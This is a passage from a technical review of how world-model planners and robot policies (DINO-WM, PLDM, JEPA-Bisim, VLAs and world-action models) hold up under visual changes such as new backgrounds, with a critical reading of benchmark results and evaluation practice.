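5. Repeat from step 1, for up to 10 or 30 rounds depending on the task, and return the final mean as the plan.

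Suppose a plan is a single number, the length of a push, and the best length is 2. Most of the first 300 draws lie between −2 and 2. The 30 draws closest to 2 average about 1.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the second round searches a much smaller region. Within a few rounds, the mean settles near 2. The method can settle on a mediocre solution when plans are longer, and it becomes harder to use as the number of action variables grows.

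In these experiments, each plan covers five predictions, and each prediction spans five simulator steps. The agent carries out all 25 steps before it plans again. Trials are limited to 50 steps, so the agent plans only twice, and misreading the first image can spoil half the trial.

Like offline value learning, the search can exploit prediction errors. It evaluates up to 9,000 sequences per plan and favours those with the lowest predicted cost, even when that cost is low only because the predictor is wrong. Offline DreamerV2 subtracts a penalty where its networks' predictions differ, but the cost above has no such term.

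### Three encoders

A predictor learns by matching its output to the encoding of the next recorded image. If the encoder learns at the same time, the two can reach zero prediction error by giving every image the same vector, which is useless for planning. The three best-known planners avoid this collapse in different ways.

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) train only the predictor. They use DINOv2, which had already learned from over a hundred million ordinary images, as a fixed encoder. DINOv2 divides an image into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers, so a latent state has 75,264 numbers. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that such features would make the world model robust and reduce the need for recordings that cover every situation.

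PLDM (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*) trains its encoder from scratch. It adds losses that keep the latent values varied and uncorrelated and make successive states similar, along with an inverse dynamics loss.

LeWorldModel replaces these extra losses with a single loss that pushes the latent states towards a normal distribution with independent components. Its latent state has only 192 numbers, and it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

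None of the three reconstructs the image, but DreamerPro's failure in the previous section showed that avoiding reconstruction does not prepare a model for a new background. If every recording has a white canvas, none of these losses determines how the encoder should respond to a blue one. PLDM's inverse dynamics loss could encourage its encoder to ignore the canvas, but when Maes and colleagues tuned PLDM for one of their tasks, the best setting gave that loss a weight of zero. DINOv2 was trained on images with many backgrounds, but a general-purpose encoder has to represent the background as well as the objects in front of it.

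### What a new background can corrupt

A policy can fail in a new scene because the encoder represents the current state incorrectly. A planner can fail for the same reason and in two other ways. Its predictor may receive a vector unlike any it was trained on and predict the wrong consequences, and the distance it computes to the goal may no longer reflect how far the objects are from their targets.

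The third problem can arise even if the other two do not. Suppose that the new background adds a fixed vector b to the encoding of the current image, that the predictor carries it along unchanged, and that the goal image still shows the old background. The planner then minimises

‖ẑ_H + b − z_g‖² = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² + 2b·(ẑ_H − z_g) + ‖b‖²

The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The middle term changes the ranking unless b is orthogonal to the directions in which the latent state encodes the objects' positions.

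For example, suppose a single number gives a block's position, the goal is 0, and b is −1. A plan that actually leaves the block at 1 has a cost of (1 − 1)² = 0, while a better plan that leaves it at −0.5 has a cost of (−0.5 − 1)² = 2.25. The planner therefore chooses the worse plan, even though it predicted the block's movement perfectly.

In this example, the two shifts cancel if the goal image also shows the new background. Taking a new goal photograph after the surroundings change might therefore help a real robot. It would not help if the encoder no longer represented the block or if the predictor's errors grew over its five steps.

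### Push-T with new colours

The clearest measurements come from Push-T, a two-dimensional simulated task in which a blue disc must push a T-shaped block into a given position. A green T on the canvas, called the anchor, serves as a landmark. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, February 2026) reports that DINO-WM succeeded in 94 per cent of trials without variation and in 10 per cent when the canvas colour changed.

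The trials behind these two figures differ in the source of their starting positions and goals, as well as in the canvas. The 94 per cent comes from trials that took both from expert recordings. When the goals came from recordings of random actions, DINO-WM succeeded in only 12 per cent of trials, with all colours unchanged.

In May, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, published a larger table in which every row, including the one without variation, uses trials from random recordings. DINO-WM's figures under variation are the same as in February, but 20.0 replaces 94 as its baseline. The following are percentages of successful trials:

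| What changes | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Canvas colour | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Disc colour | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Block colour | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Anchor colour | 14.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Anchor position | 32.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Disc size | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Disc shape | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Block shape | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

A new canvas colour costs LeWorldModel and PLDM almost nine tenths of their successes. PLDM doesn't suffer at all when the disc changes shape, but it nearly always fails when the disc changes colour, so it may be locating the disc by its colour. (Changes of size and shape can also alter how a push moves the block, so they are not pure distractions.)

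The choice of colour also matters. LeWorldModel still did well on near-white and green canvases, but its success collapsed on strongly red, blue or purple ones. Maes and colleagues suggest that the model relies on contrasts between particular colours instead of the geometry of the task, and that green does less harm because the anchor is green. In a separate test, the planners still worked with a few distracting squares on the screen but soon failed as more were added.

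A stable prediction error under colour changes is poor evidence that a world model will plan robustly. In an earlier experiment in *LeWorldModel*, Maes and colleagues suddenly changed an object's colour or position halfway through a recording. The position change clearly raised the model's prediction error, but the colour change did not raise it significantly. The later table shows that the same type of model can still fail to reach its goal when colours change.

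### Low baselines and small samples

All three models learned from expert recordings. On goals taken from such recordings, LeWorldModel succeeded in 94 per cent of trials in May, DINO-WM in 92 and PLDM in 78. Goals produced by random actions place the disc and block in arrangements that an expert seldom produces, so the models have to extrapolate even when every colour is familiar. Switching to these goals was enough to lower the success rate by 43 percentage points for LeWorldModel, 72 for DINO-WM and 27 for PLDM.

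DINO-WM's small further drop on a new canvas is therefore no sign of robustness. Its success rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, so it retains half, while the other two retain 12 per cent. But it had already lost most of its ability before the canvas changed. The correction for random behaviour matters here too. After 25 random steps the block may hardly have moved, so an agent that does almost nothing could pass some trials. The table gives no score for such an agent. If it passed 6 per cent, DINO-WM's corrected figure would be

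(10 − 6) / (20 − 6) = 0.29

and if it passed 10 per cent, the figure would be zero.

The number of trials adds to the uncertainty. Maes and colleagues used 50 trials for the comparison on expert goals and 256 for an analysis of prediction errors, but they do not give the number for the table of variations. Every entry in the table except 50.8 per cent is a multiple of 2 per cent, which suggests 50 trials, while 50.8 per cent matches 130 successes out of 256. If this is right, DINO-WM went from ten successes to five, and the 95 per cent intervals, roughly 11 to 33 per cent and 4 to 21 per cent, overlap widely. The difference between 6 and 10 per cent on the new canvas is three successes against five, too small to show which planner copes best, but the fall from 50.8 to 6 per cent is far too large to be chance.

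On expert goals, behavioural cloning with the goal image as an extra input succeeded in 75 per cent of Push-T trials, close to PLDM's 78. However, the table of variations covers only the three planners and no model-free agent. It shows that a world model does not protect an agent against new colours, but it does not show whether a model-free agent would have done better or worse.

It also leaves out the most useful condition for judging the effect of appearance alone, a new canvas with expert goals. A planner that starts at 94 per cent can fall much further than one that starts at 20, and the arrangements of disc and block would be familiar. Without that condition, some of the drop could come from the combination of unfamiliar colours and positions.

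### Treating states with the same future as the same

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) tries to make DINO-WM ignore backgrounds by adding a second, trainable encoder on top of DINOv2. This encoder learns from a loss based on bisimulation and reduces each patch from 384 numbers to 32, which the predictor and planner then use.

Two states are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and lead, with the same probabilities, to next states that are themselves bisimilar. A ball at a certain place in a maze, moving at a certain speed, is bisimilar to the same ball in front of another wallpaper. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance. For a given policy, it is

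d(z, z') = |r(z) − r(z')| + γ W(P(·|z), P(·|z'))

where r is the expected reward and P the distribution of the next state. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. W measures this with d itself, so differences further in the future count as well. Two states that differ only in their wallpaper have a distance of zero.

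Toso and colleagues drop the reward term because their recordings contain no rewards. This has a larger effect than they suggest, because the metric then treats all states as equal, including a ball at the start of the maze and one at the exit. Let D be the largest distance between any two states. The Wasserstein distance cannot exceed D, so without rewards D is at most γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero. Their guarantee on planning costs has the same problem, because it assumes the encoder approximately preserves this metric.

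The prediction loss and a second loss, which keeps the latent states varied, prevent the encoder from mapping every image to the same state. The design of the second loss may explain much of the robustness. Toso and colleagues noticed that the direction in which DINOv2's features vary most, their first principal component, mainly reflects the background and layout. They therefore stop requiring variation in that direction after an initial phase of training. They plotted the latent states of three situations, each in front of three backgrounds. After 50 epochs with the ordinary loss, the backgrounds were still clearly separate. After 40 more epochs with the modified loss, states of the same situation lay closer together across backgrounds. The longer training may have contributed, but the plot suggests that the bisimulation loss was not enough by itself.

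The new backgrounds appear only in the test, so no two training images show the same situation against different backgrounds. The training data therefore contain no direct example of the equivalence that the bisimulation loss is supposed to teach.

### JEPA-Bisim against more varied images

Whatever the mechanism, the results on PointMaze, in which a ball has to roll to a target, are good. The comparison includes a version of DINO-WM that learned from partly randomised images, with new colours and gradients in the background of 40 per cent of the training data. The table converts the published losses into percentages of successful trials:

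| Test scene | DINO-WM | DINO-WM, randomised images | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 82 | 78 |
| Slight colour change | 72 | 82 | 80 |
| Colour gradient | 60 | 82 | 76 |
| Large colour change | 56 | 68 | 86 |
| Large colour gradient | 48 | 64 | 78 |
| Moving dots | 78 | 82 | 82 |

Averaged over the five altered scenes, DINO-WM scores 63 per cent, DINO-WM with randomised images 76 and JEPA-Bisim 80. Randomised images thus provide almost three quarters of JEPA-Bisim's improvement without any change to the model. They help most with mild changes and less with the large gradient, which the randomised data did not cover. JEPA-Bisim leads only in the two scenes with large changes. With 50 pairs of start and goal per scene, each scene's figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so JEPA-Bisim's lead over plain DINO-WM under the large gradient is reliable, but most of its differences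 from the randomised version are not. Toso and colleagues did not combine the two methods.

The pretrained features matter as well. When the whole encoder was trained from scratch with the same approach, success fell from 68 per cent in the original scene to 26 per cent under the large colour change. With features from iBOT, another pretrained encoder, success stayed at 72 per cent. DINO-WM's results show that pretrained features alone do not give robustness, so the method seems to need both the features and a way to suppress the background information in them.

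On Push-T, both models learned from only 1,000 samples. JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 36 per cent of trials in the original scene, and DINO-WM in 48 per cent. Over five altered scenes, however, JEPA-Bisim lost an average of 8 per cent of its original success rate and DINO-WM lost 48 per cent, leaving them at about 33 and 25 per cent. Both baselines are far below the 92 per cent that DINO-WM reached with the full expert dataset, so the experiment does not show whether JEPA-Bisim would keep its advantage in altered scenes if both models had plenty of data.

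### Planners and model-free agents on the same recordings

Sobal and colleagues compare planning with model-free learning, which the other studies do not. They trained PLDM and five model-free methods on the same reward-free recordings. In the simplest task, the agent sees two rooms from above and must steer a dot from one to the other through a door. With three million steps of good data, the model-free methods reached the goal in 86 to 100 per cent of trials, and PLDM reached it in 80 per cent.

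The ranking changed when the data got worse. With recordings in which the dot never passed through the door, PLDM succeeded in 34 per cent of trials and four of the five model-free methods in 8 to 26 per cent. The fifth, HILP, still succeeded every time. HILP learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, along with a policy that can move in any direction through that space. PLDM and HILP also coped best with recordings of random movement. The other methods learn to reach goals that appear later in the same recording, and a randomly moving dot never gets far. Offline DreamerV2 and SeMOPO also had their largest advantage on poor data.

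Sobal and colleagues trained all methods on random movement recorded in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, then tested them in mazes with different walls. PLDM did best, even after training on only five layouts, and the model-free methods got worse as the test layouts became less similar to the training ones. When training and testing used one fixed maze, every method solved at least 97 per cent of trials, so the task was not too hard for any of them.

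This test changes the maze's layout, not its appearance. A moved wall changes where the ball can go and which route is right, so an agent that ignored it would fail. PLDM can recognise walls in the image, predict that the ball will stop at them, and search for a way round, whereas a policy must have learned suitable routes in advance. A new wall colour would instead test whether the encoder still recognises a wall, and planning offers no obvious advantage there. All methods used the same data, but their networks may not have been equally suited to the task. In the mazes, PLDM's latent state is a grid that preserves the layout of the image, and its predictor applies the same local rule everywhere, which probably helps when walls move.

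Planning is also slow. PLDM took 13.4 seconds for a 200-step episode in the two rooms, compared with 0.12 seconds for a typical model-free policy. Sobal and colleagues caution that they tested only simple navigation tasks and that the findings may not carry over to physical robots.

Comparing planners with model-free agents under the same changes in appearance would now be easy. The platform of Maes and colleagues already includes three model-free methods alongside the planners, can change the canvas colour with a single setting, and runs a planning experiment in a few minutes on one graphics processor. Its model-free methods use DINOv2 features, as DINO-WM does, so testing one of them and DINO-WM on expert goals with the same new canvas colours would show how much planning adds when both agents use the same encoder.

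## Robot policies with and without prediction of the future

A planner needs its world model for every decision. Many robot policies of 2026 instead learn to output actions directly, though their designers may also train them to predict what the cameras will show next. The question is whether this extra training makes a policy more robust to visual change. Lu and colleagues raised a similar question with Offline DreamerV2 and DrQ+BC, but the newer policies mostly learn by imitation and start from large networks already trained on images, text or video. Results from these policies are therefore relevant to the comparison of offline agents but do not replicate it.

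The most careful experiment so far found that robot policies benefit modestly from predicting the future. Comparisons between published models give conflicting results, mainly because the models differ in much more than whether they predict.

### Vision-language-action models and world-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually starts from a vision-language model, a network trained on images paired with text. The VLA turns camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. A world-action model (WAM) usually starts from a video generator. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a WAM as a model that is trained on future observations as well as actions and can use its predictions of the future to help choose actions.

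Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, express the difference in probabilities. A VLA learns

p(a_t | h_t)

where h_t is the current situation and a_t the action. A WAM learns the next situation and the action together, or one after the other:

p(h_{t+1}, a_t | h_t) or p(h_{t+1} | h_t) g(a_t | h_t, h_{t+1})

The factor g is an inverse dynamics model, the kind of network with which ACRO trains its encoder.

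*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) sorts WAMs by when they predict images. Cosmos-Policy predicts images and actions together, while LingBot-VA predicts images before actions. Fast-WAM predicts images only during training, not when the robot acts.

The argument for training a network to predict video is that it must represent objects to predict how they move when pushed. The drawback, as with reconstruction, is that predicting every pixel also requires representing irrelevant details, such as the wood grain of the table.

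### Seven kinds of perturbation

LIBERO is a set of 40 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, with about 50 demonstrations each. Good policies now solve more than 95 per cent of its trials, so it no longer separates them well. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters the same tasks in seven ways:

- Camera: the viewpoint moves, turns or comes closer.
- Robot: the arm starts with different joint angles.
- Language: the instruction has a new wording or irrelevant additions.
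- Light: the direction, colour and highlights change.
- Background: surfaces and surroundings have new textures.
- Noise: blur, fog or similar damage affects the image.
- Layout: extra objects appear, and the target objects shift.

Changes to the camera, light, background or noise are pure distractions, while a new starting posture or a shifted target changes the right action. The usual score pools all seven kinds of change over 10,030 episodes, so it can hide a weakness to one kind. X-VLA, a VLA, averages 71.4 per cent and succeeds in 96.0 per cent of trials with new backgrounds. One WAM has a slightly higher average, 74.7 per cent, but succeeds in only 62.0 per cent of those trials.

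In the standard test, policies learn from the unaltered LIBERO demonstrations. The perturbations don't appear in those demonstrations, but a pretrained network's earlier training data may include thousands of other tables and lamps.

### One backbone, four forms of prediction

In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of future prediction, which comparisons between published models cannot replace. They attached an action network to Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, and trained both on LIBERO. They then repeated the training with four forms of future prediction, using the same demonstrations, random seed and 50,000 training steps.

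The policies predict features instead of pixels. A frozen encoder turns the images 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps ahead into vectors z, and the policy's predictions ẑ should point in the same direction:

L = L_action + 0.1 (1 − cos(ẑ, z))

If a prediction is 60 degrees off, the cosine is 0.5 and the extra loss is 0.05. The four forms differ in where the prediction happens and what the action network receives from it:

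- In implicit alignment, a small added network predicts the future features from the backbone's own visual vectors. The robot runs without this network, so the finished policy is no larger or slower than before.
- In the query form, 16 learned vectors join the backbone's input and gather what they need to predict the future. The action network reads these vectors along with the image and the instruction.
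- The future expert is a second network that runs beside the backbone. It starts from the encoder's features of the current image, and the action network reads its intermediate results at every layer.
- The external predictor is a separate network that finishes its prediction first. The action network then receives the predicted features themselves.

The following table gives the percentage of successful trials when DINOv3, a successor to the DINOv2 encoder in DINO-WM, supplies the features:

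| Test | Actions only | Alignment | Query | Future expert | External predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.7 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Camera | 48.2 | 58.0 | 54.4 | 59.7 | 55.7 |
| Robot | 51.4 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 53.5 | 46.8 |
| Language | 91.4 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| Light | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 96.8 |
| Background | 92.9 | 93.5 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Noise | 65.3 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
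| Layout | 71.3 | 73.9 | 69.5 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| All seven | 71.8 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 |

All four forms of prediction raise the overall score, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. Ma and colleagues retrained the best one with three random seeds and got 76.4 ± 1.0, against 71.4 ± 0.4 for the policy without prediction, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance differences between training runs.

With new backgrounds, adding prediction lowers the failure rate from 7.1 to as little as 3.7 per cent, a reduction of nearly half, though there were few failures to begin with. Even without prediction, the policy retains 96 per cent of its original success rate when the background changes. DrQ+BC, which also lacked a world model, retained about 1 per cent in 2022. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but a policy can evidently cope with a new tabletop without predicting the future,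 probably because its backbone was previously trained on varied images.

Camera changes remain much harder. Prediction helped with them more than with any other kind of change, but the best policy still fails in four of ten trials.

### How much of the gain comes from predicting

The future expert adds a network and an extra view of the current image as well as a prediction task. Ma and colleagues separated these by adding them one at a time:

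| Version | All seven | Background | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.8 | 92.9 | 48.2 |
| With DINOv3 features of the current image | 72.5 | 93.3 | 49.9 |
| With the extra network, no prediction loss | 73.6 | 93.6 | 56.5 |
| Extra network predicts current features | 74.0 | 92.7 | 55.2 |
| Extra network predicts future features | 76.2 | 95.9 | 59.7 |

Of the 4.4 points gained overall, 1.8 come without any prediction. The share is much larger for camera changes, at 8.3 of 11.5 points, so most of that improvement has little to do with predicting the future. But for backgrounds, 2.3 of the 3.0 points appear only when the network has to predict future features, and predicting current features does not help at all.

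However, these results come from single training runs, and the standard deviation between seeds is as high as one point, so a difference of about two points is only suggestive.

The benefit also depends on having enough demonstrations. With a quarter of the data, the policy without prediction succeeded in 79.1 per cent of trials with new backgrounds. The future expert raised this to 84.3 per cent, but alignment lowered it to 77.3, the external predictor to 73.8 and the query form to 63.0. Ma and colleagues think the query vectors need more demonstrations to learn a useful summary of the future.

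### Why semantic features are the safer target

Ma and colleagues also tried five other encoders as the source of the features. ImageVAE and WanVAE are autoencoders, one for images and one for video. DINOv3 and SigLIP produce semantic features, which reflect what kind of thing is at each place in the image. VGGT captures three-dimensional geometry, and V-JEPA 2.1 learns from video by predicting hidden parts of it as features. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates over the four forms of prediction, for comparison with 71.8 and 92.9 per cent without prediction:

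| Source of the features | All seven | Background |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 72.9 to 76.2 | 93.5 to 96.3 |
| SigLIP | 73.1 to 74.5 | 92.3 to 94.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 70.7 to 77.8 | 91.9 to 95.4 |
| VGGT | 70.2 to 73.4 | 91.5 to 94.6 |
| ImageVAE | 71.8 to 74.7 | 89.9 to 94.3 |
| WanVAE | 70.4 to 73.2 | 86.3 to 95.1 |

Only DINOv3 and SigLIP improved the overall score in all four forms, and only DINOv3 never lowered the score on backgrounds. V-JEPA 2.1 with the future expert had the highest overall score, 77.8 per cent. With the same features, the external predictor did slightly worse than no prediction. Repeated runs confirmed both V-JEPA 2.1 results.

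Predicting an autoencoder's vectors probably hurts performance for the same reason that training an encoder to reconstruct the image does. A cup's semantic features change less than those vectors when the surface under the cup changes, so training a policy to predict semantic features can focus it on where the cup will be.

The WanVAE results suggest a second mechanism. Success with new backgrounds was 95.1 and 92.6 per cent in the alignment and query forms, which use the encoder only during training. It was 89.7 and 86.3 per cent in the other two forms, which also use the encoder to process the current image while the robot acts. Part of the harm may therefore come from feeding the policy pixel-level features of an unfamiliar scene, rather than from having learned to predict them. ImageVAE does not fit this pattern, since its lowest score with new backgrounds came with alignment.

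### A harder test and a stronger backbone

New textures alone are a mild test for these policies. Ma and colleagues also used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated robot with two arms. The policies trained on clean scenes, then faced clutter, new lighting, new textures and a different table height all at once:

| Policy | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, actions only | 52.3 | 12.7 | 24% |
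| with alignment | 62.3 | 14.8 | 24% |
| with query | 64.7 | 12.6 | 19% |
| with future expert | 62.6 | 14.0 | 22% |
| with external predictor | 60.7 | 11.8 | 19% |
| π0.5, actions only | 69.1 | 46.4 | 67% |
| with alignment | 63.6 | 41.0 | 64% |
| with future expert | 71.3 | 49.7 | 70% |

With the Qwen backbone, prediction made the policies much better in clean scenes but hardly better in randomised ones. None of the four policies with prediction kept a larger share of its clean-scene success in randomised scenes than the policy without prediction. The gains in clean scenes were largest on long tasks, at 16.5 to 26.3 points. On a real robot arm, prediction raised the average success rate from 45.0 per cent to between 56.3 and 73.8, and the future expert's advantage was clearest with moving objects. The real-robot test did not include altered scenes. Prediction seems to help a robot keep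 track of a long or fast-moving task more than it helps with unfamiliar scenery.

Switching the backbone to π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence already trained on data from many robots and environments, raised success in randomised scenes by 34 points. This was ten times the gain from then adding the best form of prediction. Ma and colleagues warn against crediting the improvement to the earlier robot data alone, because the two backbones also differ in size, image encoder and action network. Alignment made π0.5 perform worse, probably because it altered visual features the trained policy already relied on. Reducing the weight of the prediction loss lessened this harm but did not eliminate it.

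### The low background scores of some world-action models

Published WAMs often do badly when the background changes. On LIBERO-Plus trials with new backgrounds, Fast-WAM succeeded 45.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for Ma and colleagues' own policy, which does not predict the future. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists 53.1 per cent for LingBot-VA.

*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that WAMs fit familiar conditions better and VLAs generalise better to new ones. Its cleanest evidence comes from two models with no earlier training on robot data. Fast-WAM did better than the VLA StarVLA on the original LIBERO tasks, but on LIBERO-Plus it averaged 51.5 per cent, compared with 74.1 for StarVLA. With new backgrounds, Fast-WAM scored 53.7 and StarVLA 95.7.

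They attribute the reversal to errors that build up when a model predicts many frames ahead. This can't fully explain Fast-WAM's result, because Fast-WAM does not generate future frames when the robot acts. Another of their explanations fits better. Fast-WAM and their own model, OpenWAM-α, both work with the vectors of an autoencoder. OpenWAM-α scored 87.1 per cent with new backgrounds, but 39.8 per cent under image noise and 33.8 per cent under camera changes.

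*What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) tests this explanation directly. The baseline is a WAM that receives and predicts only autoencoder vectors. The experiment adds features from one other frozen encoder, which the model also learns to predict, and leaves the demonstrations and training schedule unchanged:

| Features | All seven | Background | Noise | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
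| Autoencoder only | 74.7 | 62.0 | 66.6 | 51.2 |
| with DINOv3 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 64.2 |
| with C-RADIOv4 | 83.5 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 62.6 |
| with VideoMAE V2 | 77.5 | 68.0 | 73.1 | 53.6 |

C-RADIOv4 is an encoder trained to imitate three others, including DINOv3. Features from VideoMAE V2, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, helped much less, but all thirteen encoders in the experiment improved the background score.

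A further test shows that most of the gain came from prediction. The model scored 81.9 per cent overall when it only had to predict future DINOv3 features, compared with 76.5 per cent when it could only read those of the current image. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' view that predicting semantic features helps. The low background scores of some WAMs are therefore better evidence against relying on autoencoder vectors alone than against prediction in general.

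Adding semantic features closed only part of the gap. The best background score with one added encoder was 86.2 per cent, still below the 92.9 per cent that Ma and colleagues got from a VLA without prediction. The two policies have different backbones, so it is unclear whether the remaining autoencoder vectors or the video generator causes the remaining difference.

### Why comparisons of published models conflict

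Zhang and colleagues judged WAMs more favourably than Wang and colleagues did, partly because they looked at different models. In their LIBERO-Plus results, Cosmos-Policy averages 82.2 per cent and π0.5 averages 85.7. After video pretraining, Cosmos-Policy was trained only on demonstrations of the tasks, while π0.5 was trained on a wide range of robot and web data. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that video pretraining can replace much of the robot data.

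The choice of model can reverse the conclusion. StarVLA also had no earlier robot training, so it is a reasonable comparison for Cosmos-Policy. Cosmos-Policy scores higher overall, 82.2 to 74.1, but Fast-WAM scores lower than StarVLA. On backgrounds StarVLA beats both WAMs, with 95.7 per cent against 88.9 for Cosmos-Policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this weakness comes from Cosmos-Policy's predicted images, which stayed accurate under noise and altered light but had distorted shapes and inconsistent colours with some new backgrounds.

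The ranking changes on two-armed tasks. On Zhang and colleagues' extended version of RoboTwin 2.0, LingBot-VA scored 91.3 per cent with new backgrounds and π0.5 scored 71.7. LingBot-VA lost less than a point relative to the original scenes, although it scored 53.1 per cent on LIBERO-Plus backgrounds. The training data probably explain much of this difference. For each RoboTwin task, the policies trained on 50 clean demonstrations and 500 in randomised scenes. New textures were therefore a familiar kind of change, whereas the LIBERO demonstrations include no such variation. LingBot-VA still made better use of the varied scenes than π0.5, which lost almost 7 points after training on the same demonstrations.

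In a controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues pretrained one WAM on either 600 hours of robot data or a mixture of robot data and first-person video of people at work, then trained it on clean RoboTwin scenes. Pretraining helped modestly in clean scenes and much more in randomised ones, and the mixture generalised better than robot data alone. A comparison between two published models with different pretraining is therefore partly a comparison of their data.

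Robustness also depends on the details of the model. *Faster-WAM* uses the same pretrained video generator as Fast-WAM but a different action network. The two perform similarly on ordinary LIBERO, but Faster-WAM does better across the perturbations.

Even the scores of a single model are uncertain. Fast-WAM's background score is 45.7 per cent in one paper and 53.7 in another. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, averaged 53.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus in an earlier evaluation and 69.4 when Zhang and colleagues ran it again. Its score under camera changes was 13.8 in the earlier evaluation and 61.0 in the later one. These differences are several times larger than the effect of prediction that Ma and colleagues measured.

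Papers also disagree about which models count as WAMs. VLA-JEPA learns to predict future features during training but does not predict them afterwards. Mai and colleagues classify it as a WAM, while Zhang and colleagues classify it as a VLA. Its background score of 93.4 per cent therefore raises the VLAs' results in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, where every WAM scores below 90 per cent.

Results from real robots are more favourable to prediction. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduces DreamZero, which generalised more than twice as well as leading VLAs to new tasks and environments. This result reflects new movements as well as new scenery. DreamZero also uses a 14-billion-parameter video generator, much larger than those of the other WAMs here, so its advantage is hard to attribute to prediction.

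### What the robot does to other objects

Success rates do not show whether a robot knocks things over on the way. Mai and colleagues measured how far objects other than the target moved in ordinary LIBERO trials. These objects moved an average of 0.017 with Cosmos-Policy and 0.036 with VLA-JEPA, but 0.687 with π0.5 and 0.736 with X-VLA. All four policies solved at least 95 per cent of the tasks. Prediction might help a policy single out the right object.

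Fast-WAM does not fit the pattern, since its figure of 0.673 is almost the same as that of π0.5. Mai and colleagues suggest that a policy loses some spatial awareness if it stops predicting when the robot acts. But VLA-JEPA also stops predicting then, and it hardly touches the other objects. Mai and colleagues describe their evidence as associative, and it cannot isolate the effect of prediction because the policies also differ in their data and encoders. The test used familiar scenes, so it did not measure how the policies handle new backgrounds.

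Predicting the future while acting slows a policy down. Zhang and colleagues measured 63 milliseconds per chunk for π0.5, 390 for Cosmos-Policy and up to 5.2 seconds for LingBot-VA in its most thorough setting. A slow policy reacts late when something in the scene changes. The future expert of Ma and colleagues adds much less delay, taking the same policy from 103 milliseconds to 136, because it predicts compact features and never generates a video.

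### Reinforcement learning inside a world model

*World-Gymnast* (February 2026) returns to the Dreamer agents' approach and trains a robot policy by reinforcement learning inside a world model, adding distractors to the training scenes. The world model supplies varied experience, much as data augmentation does, but it also lets the policy learn from the predicted results of its own actions in cluttered scenes.

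This works only if the world model predicts correctly when distractors are present. Cosmos-Policy predicted distorted images in front of unusual backgrounds, so the predictions are worth checking. If a predicted cup changes shape when the tabletop changes, the policy trains on the wrong consequences of its actions. A fair test would also need a second policy that imitates demonstrations with the same distractors added to the images, because any improvement could otherwise come from the extra visual variety alone.

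## Testing before deployment and detecting distraction in operation

A company that wants to send a robot into a customer's warehouse has one trained policy and a few places to test it, and must use those tests to estimate how often the policy will fail elsewhere. Most experiments so far have instead compared how well two methods cope with distractions, and some relied on information the company would not have.

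### Scenes for training, tuning and testing

Suppose the recordings show the robot in front of forty different walls. Setting ten walls aside for the test shows how well the policy performs on new examples of a familiar kind of change. To learn about new kinds, the tester has to leave a whole kind out of the training data, for example by recording all the walls from one camera position and moving the camera only for the test. Repeating this with lighting, floor colour and clutter gives several estimates of how much an unanticipated change might reduce performance. In DMC-VB, Ortiz and colleagues held out only new examples of familiar kinds of change.

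The tester also has to fix every setting before running the policy on the test scenes. DMC-VB's main scores don't meet this condition, because Ortiz and colleagues trained each agent for 400,000 steps, tested it every 20,000 steps on 30 episodes, and reported the best result. If an agent's true score were 500 throughout and each test had a standard error of 25 points, the reported score would average about 547, because the highest of 20 normally distributed numbers lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the true score rises and falls during training, the best version of the agent may be better than the last one, but the company could find that version only by trying all 20 in the customer's warehouse.

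V-D4RL has a similar problem with the weight of Offline DreamerV2's disagreement penalty, which Lu and colleagues changed for three of the datasets without stating which scores guided the choice. The world-model agent in the distraction test used one of these changed weights because it learned from random data, while DrQ+BC used the same cloning weight everywhere. CQL, a model-free method that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data, depended more on tuning. Lu and colleagues tried six weights for it and settled on values from 0.5 to 20, depending on the dataset, a choice that someone with only recordings could not have made by comparing scores.

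The usual remedy is to set aside a third group of scenes for tuning. The tester uses those to pick the checkpoint and the weights, then runs the chosen policy once on the test scenes. If the tester changes a setting because the result is disappointing, the test scenes have become tuning scenes and the next test needs new ones.

### How many trials are enough

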